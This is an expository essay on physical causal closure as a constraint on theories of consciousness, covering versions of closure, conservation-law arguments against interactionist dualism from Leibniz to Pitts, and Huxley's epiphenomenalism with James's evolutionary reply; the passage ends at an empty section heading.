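# Physical closure as a constraint on theories of consciousness

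## What physical closure says and what a theory of consciousness adds to physics

Physical closure is the thesis that physical events never need a non-physical cause. It is also called the causal closure of the physical, the completeness of physics, or simply closure. If it is true, events such as a stone falling or an arm moving have sufficient physical causes, however far back we trace their history. Closure is the key premise of a well-known argument for physicalism, the view that everything, including experience, is physical or fixed by the physical. Some philosophers who reject physicalism still accept closure.

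Closure bears on consciousness because brains are physical. Consciousness here means experience, or what it is like to see, feel or think something. Researchers who propose a theory of consciousness want to know which brain events go with which experiences. Closure leaves them free to answer this, but if it holds, they may not alter the account that physicists and biologists give of the brain events themselves.

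### A red light, a button and a disk

Nobody can observe another person's experience, so researchers rely on reports. A report is any physical sign a subject gives of an experience, such as a word or the press of a button. Many experiments on consciousness resemble one in which a subject sees a red lamp, feels that she sees red, and presses a button. A cable carries the signal to a computer, which stores it on a hard disk.

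In rough physical terms, the episode begins when light reaches the retina and sets off a reaction in its cone cells. Signals travel along the optic nerve to the visual cortex, activity spreads from there to the motor cortex, impulses run down the spinal cord and along the arm, and a muscle pulls the finger down. The button closes a circuit, a pulse passes through the cable, and the disk's writing head magnetises tiny regions of a metal film, each in one of two directions. Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, use a button, a cable and a disk of this kind to point out that two copies of a disk cannot differ in their data without differing somewhere in their magnetisation. Whatever determines the magnetisation therefore also determines the data, and magnetisation falls under ordinary physics.

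The feeling of seeing red is not part of that account. Neuroscientists cannot yet describe every step between retina and finger, but the missing steps would only involve more cells, molecules and charges. A theory of consciousness adds a link such as "when activity of this kind occurs in a brain, its owner has that experience". The psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace model could be read this way. In it, information goes onto a sort of communal blackboard that all the brain's specialised processors can read, and the link would be that the contents of the blackboard are the contents of experience.

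Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing the link is. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) took it to be a new law of nature. He proposed that experience is as basic as mass or charge, and that "psychophysical" laws tie it to physical processes. These laws supplement the laws of physics without interfering with them, because the laws of physics already seem to form a closed system. Chalmers compared this step with the nineteenth-century decision to treat electric charge as fundamental after mechanical explanations of it had failed. The comparison is limited because physicists needed charge to predict how bodies move, whereas Chalmers's laws make no difference to how anything moves.

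Other philosophers take the link to be an identity, meaning that the experience is the brain activity, just as water is H2O. On this view the theory adds nothing to the world, but it still contains a statement that no physics textbook does. Chalmers later argued in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* that such an identity has to go into the theory as a basic principle, much as a law would. He reasoned that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that water is H2O, but could not work out in the same way that a certain brain state is the experience of red.

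A few theories go further and change the physical account, for instance by making neurons evolve differently when consciousness is present. Closure excludes these, and here it acts as a rule for theories as well as a claim about the world. Kim, one of the main writers on the subject, connected the two when he wrote that to explain a physical event "we never need to go outside of the physical realm". In Kleiner and Hartmann's version of the rule, every physical event that a theory of consciousness is committed to must match, without change of content, an event that natural science describes. This requirement can be called the embedding condition.

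### Versions of closure

The formula "every physical event has a physical cause" is too strong in one way and too weak in another, as the philosopher Montero argues in *Varieties of Causal Closure* (2003). It is too strong because the Big Bang may be a physical event with no cause. It is too weak because it would hold even if physical causes were only part of what was needed, for example if a person's finger moved only when an immaterial mind added to what her neurons did. Montero instead requires that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause, where a sufficient cause is enough by itself to bring about the effect. This is the weak form of closure, and it is what people mean by "closure" when they don't specify further.

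In the button example, if anything suffices for the press, then something physical does, such as the state of the subject's nervous system and her surroundings a tenth of a second earlier. The weak form does not exclude a second cause. A non-physical experience of red could also cause the press, provided the neurons would have produced the press without it. When an event has two distinct causes that are each sufficient for it, philosophers call it overdetermined. *Philosophical Naturalism* (Papineau 1993) gives the example of a man struck by a bullet and a bolt of lightning at the same moment, either of which would have killed him. Few philosophers believe that every deliberate movement is overdetermined, but they need a separate premise to rule it out.

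The weak form also allows a non-physical experience to be a link in a causal chain, as Lowe (2000) points out in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*. Suppose activity in the visual cortex causes a non-physical experience of red, and the experience causes the activity in the motor cortex that moves the finger. If causation is transitive, the visual activity is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, as closure requires. Yet the finger would not move without the experience. Nor does the experience overdetermine the movement, since neither it nor the visual activity would have caused it without the other. Garcia (2014), in *Closing in on Causal Closure*, gives a parallel example with a brain event, a felt pain and a grimace, and calls closure "pure" when it requires a direct physical cause with no non-physical link in between. Montero had ruled out such cases in a footnote by requiring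 a sufficient physical cause to be entirely physical.

Lowe considered a different repair, on which a physical event must have a sufficient physical cause at every time at which it has any cause. Suppose the visual activity comes 100 milliseconds before the press and the experience 90 milliseconds before. The repaired principle then requires a sufficient physical cause at 90 milliseconds as well, and at every other instant in the interval. Lowe thought this extravagant, since nobody has evidence about each instant. That seems hasty, because physicists don't establish laws one instant at a time. A law on which a system's state at one moment determines its state at the next covers the whole interval. The objection then reduces to the empirical question of whether such laws hold without exception inside brains.

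Garcia adds the requirement that an event's physical properties be sufficient for its physical effects. This matters for views on which experiences are properties of brain events. Suppose an event in the visual cortex has a physical property, a certain pattern of firing, and a non-physical one, the feel of red. If the event moves the finger only because it has both, then a physical event is a sufficient cause of the press, but its physical properties are not enough. The philosopher Fred Dretske gives an example of the opposite case, in which an opera singer shatters a glass with a high C. The pitch breaks the glass, and the meaning of the word she sings plays no part. Closure puts pressure on a dualist about properties only if it means that the physical properties suffice, as the pitch does. If closure means this and also bans non-physical links, a non-physical experience can cause the press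 only by overdetermination.

Strong closure is the thesis that physical events have only physical causes, so it implies that the press has no non-physical cause, not even a redundant one. This makes it an awkward premise in an argument against dualism. As Lowe observes, anyone who grants strong closure and also thinks that experiences move fingers has already conceded that those experiences are physical, so a dualist who believes in such effects will reject strong closure.

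Kim sometimes put closure more strongly, as a ban on causal chains that cross between the physical and the non-physical in either direction. In this two-way form, a non-physical experience could not cause someone to press the button, and the red lamp could not produce such an experience. A dualist who accepted it would have to adopt parallelism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes as minds and bodies running in tandem without influencing each other. The two-way form implies strong closure, and strong closure implies the weak form, but neither implication holds in reverse. Montero sets the two-way form aside because its added claim, that nothing physical has non-physical effects, is so hard to support. For all anyone knows, physical processes have non-physical effects that do nothing further, and these would pose no problem for physics.

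All of this assumes that events have sufficient causes, but many quantum events seem not to have them. One of two identical radioactive atoms may decay today and the other in a thousand years. The weak form does not cover such events, and if the world is quantum throughout, it may be true only because it applies to nothing. The usual remedy is to count a cause as sufficient when it fixes the chances of its effects. In Papineau's formulation, prior physical events, under physical laws, determine each physical event or its chances. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, get the same result by claiming that physical conditions and laws determine each physical event "in so far as it is determined at all".

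Suppose the state of the subject's brain gives a 90 per cent chance that she will press within the next second. An experience that raised the chance to 95 per cent would violate the chance form of closure, although no one could detect the violation from a single press. An experience that independently fixed the chance at the same 90 per cent would not violate it, so this form of closure, too, allows overdetermination.

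If physics is closed, it is unusual among the sciences. Papineau points out that meteorology is not closed, because a butterfly's wingbeat, which is not weather, can help cause a cyclone. Psychology is not closed either, because sitting on a drawing pin, which is not a mental event, can cause pain.

### What "physical" means

Every version of closure depends on the word "physical", and the philosopher of science Carl Hempel thought the word raised a problem. In 1980, discussing the claim that physics can supply a single language for all of science, he asked, "The language of what physics is meant?" (quoted in Gabbani 2013, *The Causal Closure of What?*). If "physical" means what today's physics describes, closure is probably false, because today's physics is incomplete. A particle discovered next week would not be physical, and whatever it caused would have a non-physical cause. If "physical"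 means what the finished physics of the future will describe, nobody can tell what closure means, because nobody knows what that physics will contain.

The physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness causes collapse, the change of a quantum system from several possible states at once to one definite state. Montero notes that if a final physics included this hypothesis, consciousness would be a fundamental feature of the world, as dualists believe, and physics would still account for it. A person's experience of red could then affect her neurons, physicists could include that effect in their equations, and closure would still be true. Closure defined by a final physics therefore doesn't constrain theories of consciousness.

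Papineau answers by starting from effects that everyone agrees are physical, such as stones falling and the matter in arms moving. He defines "physics" as the science of whatever is needed to explain these effects fully. Physics is then complete by definition, so his substantive claim is that the full explanation uses no mental categories. He expects physics to need additions to its present stock of energy, fields and spacetime, but no mental ones, and he offers this as an empirical bet based on the record of science so far.

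Montero puts the same thought into the definition: for the purposes of the mind-body problem, "physical" means "fundamentally nonmental". Montero and Papineau warn that without "fundamentally", the view that an experience is a physical state would contradict itself. An experience that consists of nothing but neurons firing is mental but not fundamentally mental. On this reading, closure implies that if the press has a sufficient cause, it has one with no fundamentally mental ingredient, and evidence could show this to be false.

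The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) objects that the definition wrongly counts élan vital, the life force that vitalists once believed in, as physical, when it would be neither mental nor physical. The same entry imagines a world whose most basic properties are both mental and physical. Such a world may be far-fetched, but a definition shouldn't make it impossible. Gabbani adds that the whole approach assumes something about which basic ingredients physicists will ever posit. The élan vital objection matters little here, because the question is whether experience moves the finger, and the answer doesn't depend on whether vital forces count as physical. The objection about the imagined world is more serious, because one of the main theories of consciousness describes a similar world.

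### The main positions

Most of these theories use supervenience, a relation between two sets of facts or properties. A supervenes on B when nothing can differ in A without differing in B. David Lewis's example is a picture made of dots: no two pictures can differ in symmetry or clutter without differing in a dot somewhere. The strength of a supervenience claim depends on which possibilities "can" covers. A dualist may agree that, given the actual laws of nature, two people with identical brains in identical surroundings have identical experiences. The physicalist must also hold that if a person experiences red, so does any physical copy of her in any possible world, even one with different laws linking brain and mind.

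Identity theorists hold that each kind of experience is a kind of physical state. On their view, the experience of seeing red is the same thing as a certain pattern of activity in the visual cortex.

Functionalists hold that an experience is whatever state plays a certain causal role. Pain, for instance, is the state that bodily damage causes and that leads to avoidance. Different materials can fill the same role, so on this view a creature with a silicon brain could be in pain.

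Property dualists hold that experiences are non-physical properties of physical things. On this view, a brain has physical properties such as mass and temperature, and it can also have the non-physical property of experiencing red.

Interactionists are dualists who hold that non-physical minds or experiences cause physical events. On their view, the laboratory subject's experience of red acts on her neurons and so helps to bring her finger down.

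Epiphenomenalists hold that physical events cause experiences, which have no physical effects. On this view, the lamp causes the experience by acting on the brain, and the brain moves the finger, but the experience does not help cause the movement.

Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, hold that physics describes only what matter does, such as how charges attract and repel. They think experience, or something like it, is what matter is in itself.

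| View | Does it add to the physical description? | Does it change physical events? | Does experience cause the button press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | No; it identifies the experience with a state already in the description | No | Yes, as one of the physical causes |
| Functionalism | No; it picks out a causal role that physical states fill | No | Yes, through the brain state that fills the role |
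| Property dualism with closure | Yes, non-physical properties and laws that tie them to the brain | No | No, or only as a redundant second cause |
| Epiphenomenalism | Yes, experiences as effects | No | No |
| Interactionism | Yes, non-physical causes | Yes, unless the causes are redundant | Yes |
| Russellian monism | Yes, an inner nature for matter | No | Yes, as the inner nature of the physical causes |

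The dualist rows overlap because property dualism is about what experiences are, while interactionism and epiphenomenalism are about what they do. A property dualist can therefore be either an interactionist or an epiphenomenalist. *The conscious mind* (Chalmers, 1996) lays out four premises that help to classify the views: (1) experience exists; (2) the physical facts do not logically settle the facts about experience; (3) if the physical facts do not settle them, physicalism is false; and (4) the physical domain is closed. Functionalists typically deny the second premise. Many identity theorists accept it but deny the third, because they think an identity can hold even where logic alone would never reveal it. Interactionists deny the fourth. Chalmers accepted all four and arrived at a property dualism that leaves physics unchanged.

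Two of the table's answers to the last question come with conditions. Many functionalists think an experience is the property of having some state or other that plays the right role, while the particular neurons do the causing. Papineau therefore speaks of causation in a "generous" sense, in which an experience causes whatever the state that realises it causes. For Russellian monists, the answer depends on what "physical" means. If it means what physics describes, the view obeys closure, and experience has effects as the inner nature of the things physicists describe. If it means "fundamentally nonmental" and matter is fundamentally experiential, then nothing is physical and closure is vacuously true.

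Interactionism is the only view in the table that implies experience ordinarily changes physical events. Unless experience is a redundant cause, interactionists have to accept that some neurons in the subject's brain behave differently than they would from physical causes alone. Descartes, for example, believed that thought moves the body.

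## Leibniz's objection to Descartes and the argument from conservation laws

In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes about his *Meditations*, in which he had argued that the soul thinks but takes up no space, and that the body takes up space but does not think. She asked how such a soul could move the "spirits", the fine matter then believed to carry movement through the nerves. In the modernised *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), she reasons that one thing moves another by pushing it, and that the result depends on the push and on the shape and surface of whatever does the pushing. Pushing requires contact and having a shape requires taking up space, but Descartes's soul could not touch anything or take up space.

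Descartes answered by comparing the soul's action on the body to the action of weight on a stone. People who think of weight as a real thing inside a stone easily conceive how it moves the stone downwards, and they don't imagine it pressing on the stone like a hand. He thought they were wrong about stones because they were misapplying a notion that humans have for conceiving how the soul moves the body. Elisabeth replied in June that she could not see how a mistaken idea about stones would help, especially when Descartes was promising to prove that weight doesn't work that way. She would sooner grant the soul matter and extension than grant an immaterial thing the power to move a body. Descartes then conceded that nobody can clearly conceive the soul's distinctness from the body and its union with the body at once, since that would mean thinking of them as both two things and one. He wrote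 that people learn about the union from ordinary life and conversation.

Most commentators treat Elisabeth's exchange with Descartes as one about causation. Stencil (2023), in *Elisabeth of Bohemia on the Soul*, argues that Elisabeth's real target was Descartes's account of the soul, because she asked him for a better definition of it. Elisabeth also wondered how a soul that can exist without the body could lose its ability to reason because of "some vapors".

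Elisabeth's question about pushing assumes that bodies move only by contact, an idea physicists gave up long ago. Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, points out that in modern field theory two things need only overlap in space to interact, and one influences the other by appearing in its equations of motion. Physicists could write an immaterial influence into such equations without supposing that it touches anything. Leibniz, about fifty years after Elisabeth's letter, raised the separate question of whether the other laws of physics would still hold if such an influence were added.

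### Speed, direction and momentum

Descartes believed that God put a fixed amount of motion into the world at the creation and has preserved it ever since. He measured it as size times speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Physics* gives the example of a body of size 3 and speed 5 colliding with a body of size 2 and speed 4. The total is 23 before the collision and must still be 23 afterwards, however the two speeds change. Speed has no direction, so a body can turn or reverse without changing the total. In one of Descartes's rules of collision, a small body strikes a larger one at rest and bounces back at its old speed, while the larger body doesn't move.

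This seems to allow the soul to affect the brain. It could steer the particles there without changing their speed, so the amount of motion in the world would stay the same.

Leibniz objected that Descartes had the wrong law. In a passage of his *Theodicy* that Pitts quotes, he named two discoveries made since Descartes's day. The first was that nature preserves a quantity of "absolute force" that differs from size times speed, and the second was that interacting bodies keep the same total direction. *Motion in Leibniz's Physics and Metaphysics* describes the result as a theory of elastic collisions that in effect conserved both kinetic energy and momentum, which is mass times velocity and therefore has a direction.

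Suppose a 1 kg body is moving east at 1 m/s and a soul turns it north without changing its speed. Its size times speed stays the same, and so does its kinetic energy of half a joule. But it loses 1 kg m/s of eastward momentum and gains 1 kg m/s of northward momentum. These changes are at right angles, so they combine to √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 kg m/s, towards the north-west. When a wall turns a ball, the wall and the Earth behind it undergo an equal change in momentum in the opposite direction, but nothing does so when a soul turns a body. Leibniz concluded that the soul could not act on the body without "a complete derangement of the laws of Nature".

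Descartes's law fails for ordinary bodies too. If the small body in his collision rule has a mass of 1 kg and a speed of 1 m/s, bouncing back changes its momentum by 2 kg m/s, and the larger body would have to recoil to conserve momentum. Leibniz therefore had reason to correct the law even without considering whether souls act on bodies.

Descartes may never have held the view that Leibniz corrected. Archer and Ragland describe a tension in his writings, which say both that the total motion in the universe is constant and that the soul produces motion in the body. Leibniz took Descartes to resolve this tension by letting the soul change only the direction of motion. Daniel Garber has defended a different reading, on which Descartes meant his conservation principle to cover only inanimate bodies, so a soul could add motion without breaking any law. Cook, in *Cartesianism And Body-Body Occasionalism*,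 finds that Leibniz was right about many of Descartes's followers, "if not about Descartes". The best modern reply to Leibniz similarly restricts the law to bodies on which nothing outside physics acts.

Leibniz's solution was pre-established harmony. In 1696 he asked his readers to imagine two clocks that agree perfectly. One clock might influence the other, a craftsman might keep adjusting them, or the maker might have built both so well that they always keep the same time. The first case corresponds to interaction between soul and body, the second to constant intervention by God, and the third to Leibniz's own view. On this view, the subject's finger in the button experiment comes down because of earlier states of her body, and her decision to press arises from earlier states of her soul. The two match because God created her body and soul to agree.

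Bodies then behave exactly as they would if there were no souls, so Leibniz in effect accepted strong closure for everything except God's original act. His view required a correspondence between soul and body, covering every thought and movement, that only a divine plan could explain.

### The objection in terms of energy

Leibniz's mechanics covered collisions but not systems held together by forces such as gravity. In 1847 the German physician and physicist Hermann von Helmholtz gave a more general law, that when bodies attract or repel one another along the lines joining them, their energy of motion plus their stored, or potential, energy stays constant. Physicists extended the principle to heat, chemical reactions and electricity, and philosophers came to state the objection to dualism in terms of energy. If an immaterial mind makes a particle move faster, the particle gains energy that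 nothing else has lost.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 1991 that this conflict with physics "is widely regarded as the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism". The philosopher Mario Bunge also claimed that energy would vanish whenever matter acted on mind. Pitts, who quotes both, sees no reason to accept Bunge's claim, since nothing implies that affecting an immaterial thing takes energy. Conservation laws therefore don't support the two-way form of closure, which also forbids physical events from having non-physical effects.

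Montero argued in 2006 that even the rest of the objection has nothing to do with conservation. As she reconstructed it, the argument rests on the claims that causation transfers energy, that anything with energy is physical, and that minds and bodies interact. Those claims already imply that the mind is physical, so the conservation law is idle. Koksvik, in *Conservation of Energy Is Relevant to Physicalism*, replied with an argument in which the law does some work. He calls a system "e-closed" if no energy flows into it or out of it, and reasons as follows:

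1. Any e-closed system conserves energy.
2. The physical world is e-closed.
3. If a non-physical mind changes a physical system, it changes the energy of that system.
4. If something non-physical changes the energy of a physical system, the physical world does not conserve energy.
5. Therefore no non-physical mind changes a physical system.

The argument does not depend on a theory of causation. Koksvik imagines an omnipotent being who moves one particle in a brain by a miracle. However the being does it, the brain's energy will very likely have changed, and no neighbouring system will have changed to compensate.

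He does not regard the argument as conclusive, because a dualist can deny the third step. The mind might only rearrange the brain in ways that leave its energy unchanged. Koksvik answers that few of the possible changes to a brain would do this, so a dualist who takes this route accepts a severe restriction. Leibniz's calculation makes the restriction more severe, because a mind that changed the direction of particles without changing their speed would conserve energy but not momentum, which must be conserved in all three directions of space.

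### Mental energy and Papineau's argument

A dualist can also deny that the physical world is e-closed. The philosopher W. D. Hart proposed that there is "psychic energy", which converts into physical energy at a fixed rate, just as the energy of motion converts into heat. Their total would then stay constant while the amount of physical energy rose and fell. Lowe notes that defining energy as something physical would not answer this proposal, because the dispute would then be about a word.

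Pitts has a better objection. In physics, a thing has energy only if it contributes its own term to the mathematical expression for total energy. Anyone who says the mind has energy therefore needs to specify that term, and Pitts thinks that unless they do, the phrase "mental energy" conflates two unrelated ideas.

In "The Rise of Physicalism" (2001), Papineau recalled that he had first thought closure followed from the conservation laws alone. He then saw that these laws do not determine what kinds of energy exist. If a special mental energy obeyed them, some physical events might depend partly on it, and closure would then be false. He therefore argued for closure from conservation together with a second premise, that there is no such energy. He supported this premise with evidence from physiology and fundamental physics.

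In *Physical Determinability*, Gibb (2015) argues that conservation laws establish physical closure only with two further assumptions about causes. The first, which she calls Redistribution, is that nothing can redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some. The second, Physical Determinability, is that a non-physical thing can help determine a physical effect only by changing the amount of energy or momentum in a system or by redistributing it.

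A collision shows why the first assumption matters. Two 1 kg balls approach each other head-on, each at 1 m/s, with a total momentum of zero and a total kinetic energy of one joule. After an elastic collision, they could fly apart at 1 m/s along any line through the point where they met, with the same totals. The forces between the balls determine which line they take. If a mind determined the line instead, it would add no energy and no net momentum. In the 1920s, C. D. Broad similarly suggested that mental events prompt transfers of energy between physical events without transferring any themselves.

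Lowe denied the second assumption. He thought that a neuroscientist who traced the causes of a deliberate movement backwards would find a tree of neural events whose many branches converged on that movement. In purely physical terms the convergence would look like a coincidence, but on Lowe's view the mental event is the reason it is not one. He gives the example of a man killed by a falling slate as he walks to the well. The death is a coincidence if a gust of wind dislodged the slate, but not if a jealous neighbour had rigged a tripwire to release it. Unlike a tripwire, which pulls on something, the mental event in Lowe's model does not act on any individual neural event or set of them, according to Gibb.

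Gibb proposes that mental events are "double preventers", meaning they prevent something that would have prevented the movement. A guard who stops a thief from cutting a cable helps keep a lamp lit without supplying any current. In the same way, Gibb holds, a mental event lets physical causes produce the movement without being one of those causes.

Both models face a dilemma. If the subject's finger would have come down in the same way without her experience, then the physical causes were enough and closure holds. If it would not have, then at some point whether a neuron fired depended on the experience, and a neuron fires by moving charged atoms across its membrane. Gibb can say that the experience did not itself push the atoms, but she still needs to explain how their motion depended on it while energy and momentum were conserved at every point.

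### Symmetry and Pitts's charge of circularity

The requirement that energy balance at every point comes from field theory. Since the late nineteenth century, physicists have treated conservation as local, meaning that the energy in any region, however small, changes only by flowing through the region's boundary. In symbols, ∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0, where ρ is the density of energy at a point and ∇·J is the rate at which energy flows away from it. A mind that took energy from one neuron and gave the same amount to another a centimetre away would keep the total constant but violate local conservation at both neurons. Pitts therefore considers it a mistake to say, as Broad did and as Gibb did in an earlier paper, that a mind could redistribute energy without violating conservation.

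The colliding balls touch, so locality alone does not rule out a mind that picks the line along which they separate. A theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918 provides a stronger constraint. It applies to laws that can be derived from a principle of least action, as those of fundamental physics can. Such laws come from a single expression, the Lagrangian, which in simple cases is kinetic energy minus potential energy. Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of the laws gives a conserved quantity. If the laws are the same at all times, energy is conserved. If they are the same in all places, momentum is conserved, and if they are the same in all directions, angular momentum is conserved.

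A falling ball makes the link between energy and time visible. Let the ball have mass m, height z and vertical speed v, and let g be the acceleration due to gravity. The Lagrangian is ½mv² − mgz and the energy is ½mv² + mgz. If g is constant, the ball gains in motion what it loses in height, and the sum stays fixed. If g changes with time, the equations of motion make the energy change at the rate

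dE/dt = m × z × dg/dt.

If g grows by 0.1 m/s² every second, the energy of a 1 kg ball 2 metres up rises at 0.2 joules per second. Pitts offers the varying g as a toy model of a soul. This g appears in the ball's equation of motion but has no equation of motion or energy of its own. An outside mind could therefore exert a force without drawing on a store of mental energy.

Noether also proved a converse, that conservation implies symmetry. If energy and momentum balance everywhere and always, the laws must be the same everywhere and always, and any mental influence on matter would have to be equally strong at every place and time. The subject's decision to press the button has no influence on Mars, or on anything a century before her birth, so a constant influence would have to be zero. For laws of this kind, strict conservation all but implies that non-physical minds do nothing to matter.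 The same applies to the colliding balls, since a mind that chose one line on one occasion would make the laws vary with time and direction.

Pitts argues that this counts against Leibniz's objection. A dualist who thinks that minds move matter already believes that physical systems are sometimes subject to an influence that varies with time and place. Conservation laws hold only if there is no such influence. Asserting that energy is conserved in the brain therefore amounts to asserting that no mind acts there, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. The German philosophers Martin Knutzen and Christian August Crusius gave a version of this reply in the eighteenth century. The mathematician Leonhard Euler, who did much to create the physics of continuous matter, was an interactionist and a critic of pre-established harmony.

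Scientists routinely extend laws to untested cases, so one could object that conservation should be extended to the brain too. Nobody checks whether energy is conserved in a particular toothbrush. Pitts replies that no one has serious arguments that toothbrushes are exceptions, whereas philosophers have such arguments about minds. The strength of this reply depends on how good those arguments are. His stronger point is that Descartes himself would have expected conservation to hold in stomachs and elbows. A result can't favour one hypothesis over another if both predict it, so a century of measurements on steam engines doesn't count against Descartes. The case for conservation in every region is only as strong as the evidence for the least examined region, which here is the living brain.

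The same point limits Koksvik's argument. Against Montero, Koksvik maintained that the evidence supports conservation only among physical things, because it comes from entirely physical systems. He granted that nobody had tested the law in the full range of circumstances. But the first step of his argument applies the law to any system with no energy flowing across its boundary, including a brain on which an outside mind exerts a force. A dualist who follows Pitts can accept all the evidence Koksvik cites and still reject that step.

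Physicists routinely account for an outside influence by replacing the zero in the local conservation law with a source term. If minds acted on matter through a source that was tiny, and zero outside brains, engines and chemical reactions would go on as before. The mathematics therefore doesn't support Bunge's fear that "physics, chemistry, biology, and economics would collapse" if minds moved matter. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield noted that gains and losses in the brain might be too small to measure, although he put the burden on interactionists to show that they would be.

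Pitts thinks that general relativity poses a harder problem for interactionists than Leibniz's objection does. Einstein's equations have no solution unless the energy and momentum of their source are conserved, so a dualist cannot simply add a term for the mind's influence. In the simplest case, where the mental influence is a single number at each point of space and time, Pitts finds that it must be constant and hence zero. He allows that this case may not be representative. A dualist could also say that Einstein's equations fail inside brains, but that is a larger claim than saying that energy is not conserved there.

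### Closure and conservation can come apart

Physics could be closed even if energy were not conserved. Lowe recalls the steady-state cosmology of Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, in which new matter appears continuously throughout the universe. Astronomers have abandoned the theory, but if it were true, energy would be created without any mind causing it. Butterfield mentions a proposed solution to the quantum measurement problem that violates conservation of energy. In such cases physical laws could still fix the chances of every physical event. A small unexplained gain of energy in a neuron would therefore not show that an experience had caused it.

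Conversely, constant totals do not establish closure, as the colliding balls show. Local conservation at every point nearly does, but an argument from it needs some reason to think that it holds in the brain. Physicists seldom test local conservation directly even in simpler systems, because what counts as energy depends on the theory in use. Pitts recommends testing whether the equations of motion hold and then checking mathematically whether they have the required symmetry. For the button press, that means testing whether the charged atoms in the subject's neurons move as ordinary electrical and chemical forces would move them.

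## Huxley's claim that experience does nothing, and James's reply from evolution

Leibniz avoided having souls act on bodies by supposing that God had matched each soul to its body in advance. In the nineteenth century some scientists defended a simpler view, epiphenomenalism, on which the brain produces experience but would behave the same way without it. The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave the best-known defence of this view in a lecture in Belfast. The American psychologist and philosopher William James replied that it didn't explain why our feelings fit what helps us survive.

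### Frogs, a sergeant and a steam whistle

Descartes thought that animals were machines with no consciousness. Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, agreed that they were machines but thought they were conscious. Animals have a less developed form of the part of the brain on which human consciousness depends, and Huxley doubted that something as complex as consciousness had appeared suddenly in humans. He then asked whether an animal's consciousness affects what it does.

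Huxley's evidence began with spinal injuries. A man whose spinal cord is cut through feels nothing in his feet and cannot move his legs at will, but his legs draw up if someone tickles his soles. Huxley inferred that the cord below the injury can produce coordinated, useful movements without consciousness. He admitted that he could not use logic to refute someone who insisted that the severed cord had its own consciousness.

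Frogs can do more. If an experimenter cuts a frog's spinal cord and dabs acid on its side below the cut, the frog wipes the acid off with the foot on that side, or eventually with the other foot if the experimenter holds the first. A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain can live for months. It appears blind and deaf, but it swims when thrown into water. If it is sitting on a hand that slowly turns over, it climbs across the edge, keeping its balance, until it sits on the back of the hand. If something irritates its skin from behind, it jumps forward and avoids a book between it and the light.

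Huxley's human case was a French sergeant whose skull had been fractured by a bullet in battle. His physician, Mesnet, reported that every few weeks the man entered an abnormal state for 15 to 30 hours. In this state he ate, smoked, dressed and went to bed at his usual times, but he did not react to pins or electric shocks, and he drank strong vinegar without grimacing. Once, while he was writing a letter, someone repeatedly pulled away the top sheet of paper. Each time he carried on writing on the sheet below, until the last sheet held only his signature. He then went back over the blank page as if reading it, and added corrections where the missing words would have been. Huxley thought that the evidence from frogs made it reasonable to regard the sergeant in this state as an unfeeling machine, though nobody could prove it either way.

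Huxley concluded that consciousness in animals is a "collateral product" of the body's working, with no more power over the body than a steam whistle has over a locomotive's machinery. The comparison is slightly off, because a whistle uses up steam. He extended the conclusion to humans, finding "no proof" that any state of consciousness changes how matter in the body moves. On his view, when the subject in the button experiment feels herself decide to press, the feeling is a sign of the brain state that moves her finger.

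The frog experiments show at most that complicated movements can happen without consciousness, which leaves open whether consciousness contributes when it is present. Huxley wrote that a frog performs "quite as well without consciousness", but by his own account the frog without its forebrain would starve rather than feed itself. The surgery destroys neurons along with any experience that depended on them, so it cannot show which loss made the difference. James pointed out that the reasoning also works in reverse. Huxley started from the unconscious spinal cord and inferred that the brain works mechanically too, while the writer George Henry Lewes started from the conscious brain and inferred that the cord must have some feeling.

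Huxley needed something like closure to get from evidence about frogs to epiphenomenalism. The mathematician W. K. Clifford stated it outright when he wrote that "the physical world gets along entirely by itself". He mocked the idea of a will that links incoming nerve signals to outgoing ones by comparing it to a train whose front and rear carriages are joined only by the friendship between the stoker and the guard.

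### James's argument from pleasure and pain

James had once agreed with Huxley. As a medical student in 1869, he began an essay defending the automaton view, but he stopped when he realised he had no proof of it. In *Are We Automata?* (1879) he argued that the evidence favoured the opposite view, and he repeated most of the case in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

Part of James's evidence was the brain's instability. He thought that a complex brain responds to such slight influences that, left to itself, it would act almost at random, like dice. Consciousness could load the dice by strengthening some nerve processes and damping others. He noted that consciousness is most intense when people hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes habitual. This part of his case is weak, because a brain could also bias its own actions by physically strengthening the connections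 that had led to good results. James conceded that an unstable brain might turn out to act appropriately on average.

His argument from pleasure and pain does not depend on any claim about instability. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Pleasures mostly go with what helps an organism, and pains with what harms it.
2. Natural selection acts only on what affects behaviour, or the working of the body more generally.
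3. If feelings affect nothing physical, then different feelings would have made no difference to behaviour or to the working of the body.
4. So if feelings affect nothing physical, natural selection has not matched them to benefit and harm, and the match is unexplained.

James observed that harmful things, such as burns, hunger and suffocation, tend to feel unpleasant, while beneficial things, such as rest after fatigue, tend to feel pleasant. An animal that enjoyed suffocating, and put its head under water because of it, would die within four or five minutes. But if pleasure and pain had no effects, he argued, there would be no reason why burning should not give "thrills of delight" and breathing cause agony. He concluded that feelings do have effects.

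James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of being drunk, but thought they involved experiences that were either not vital or not universal. The physiologist Adolf Fick had remarked that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would either hate it or be able to drink it safely. James also considered the objection that the agony of suffocation is only a symptom of blocked nerve signals. He replied that this might be true of an automatic process like breathing without being true of hunger or hesitant actions. He added that breathing itself might have become automatic through habits that feelings once guided.

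### Two lineages with swapped feelings

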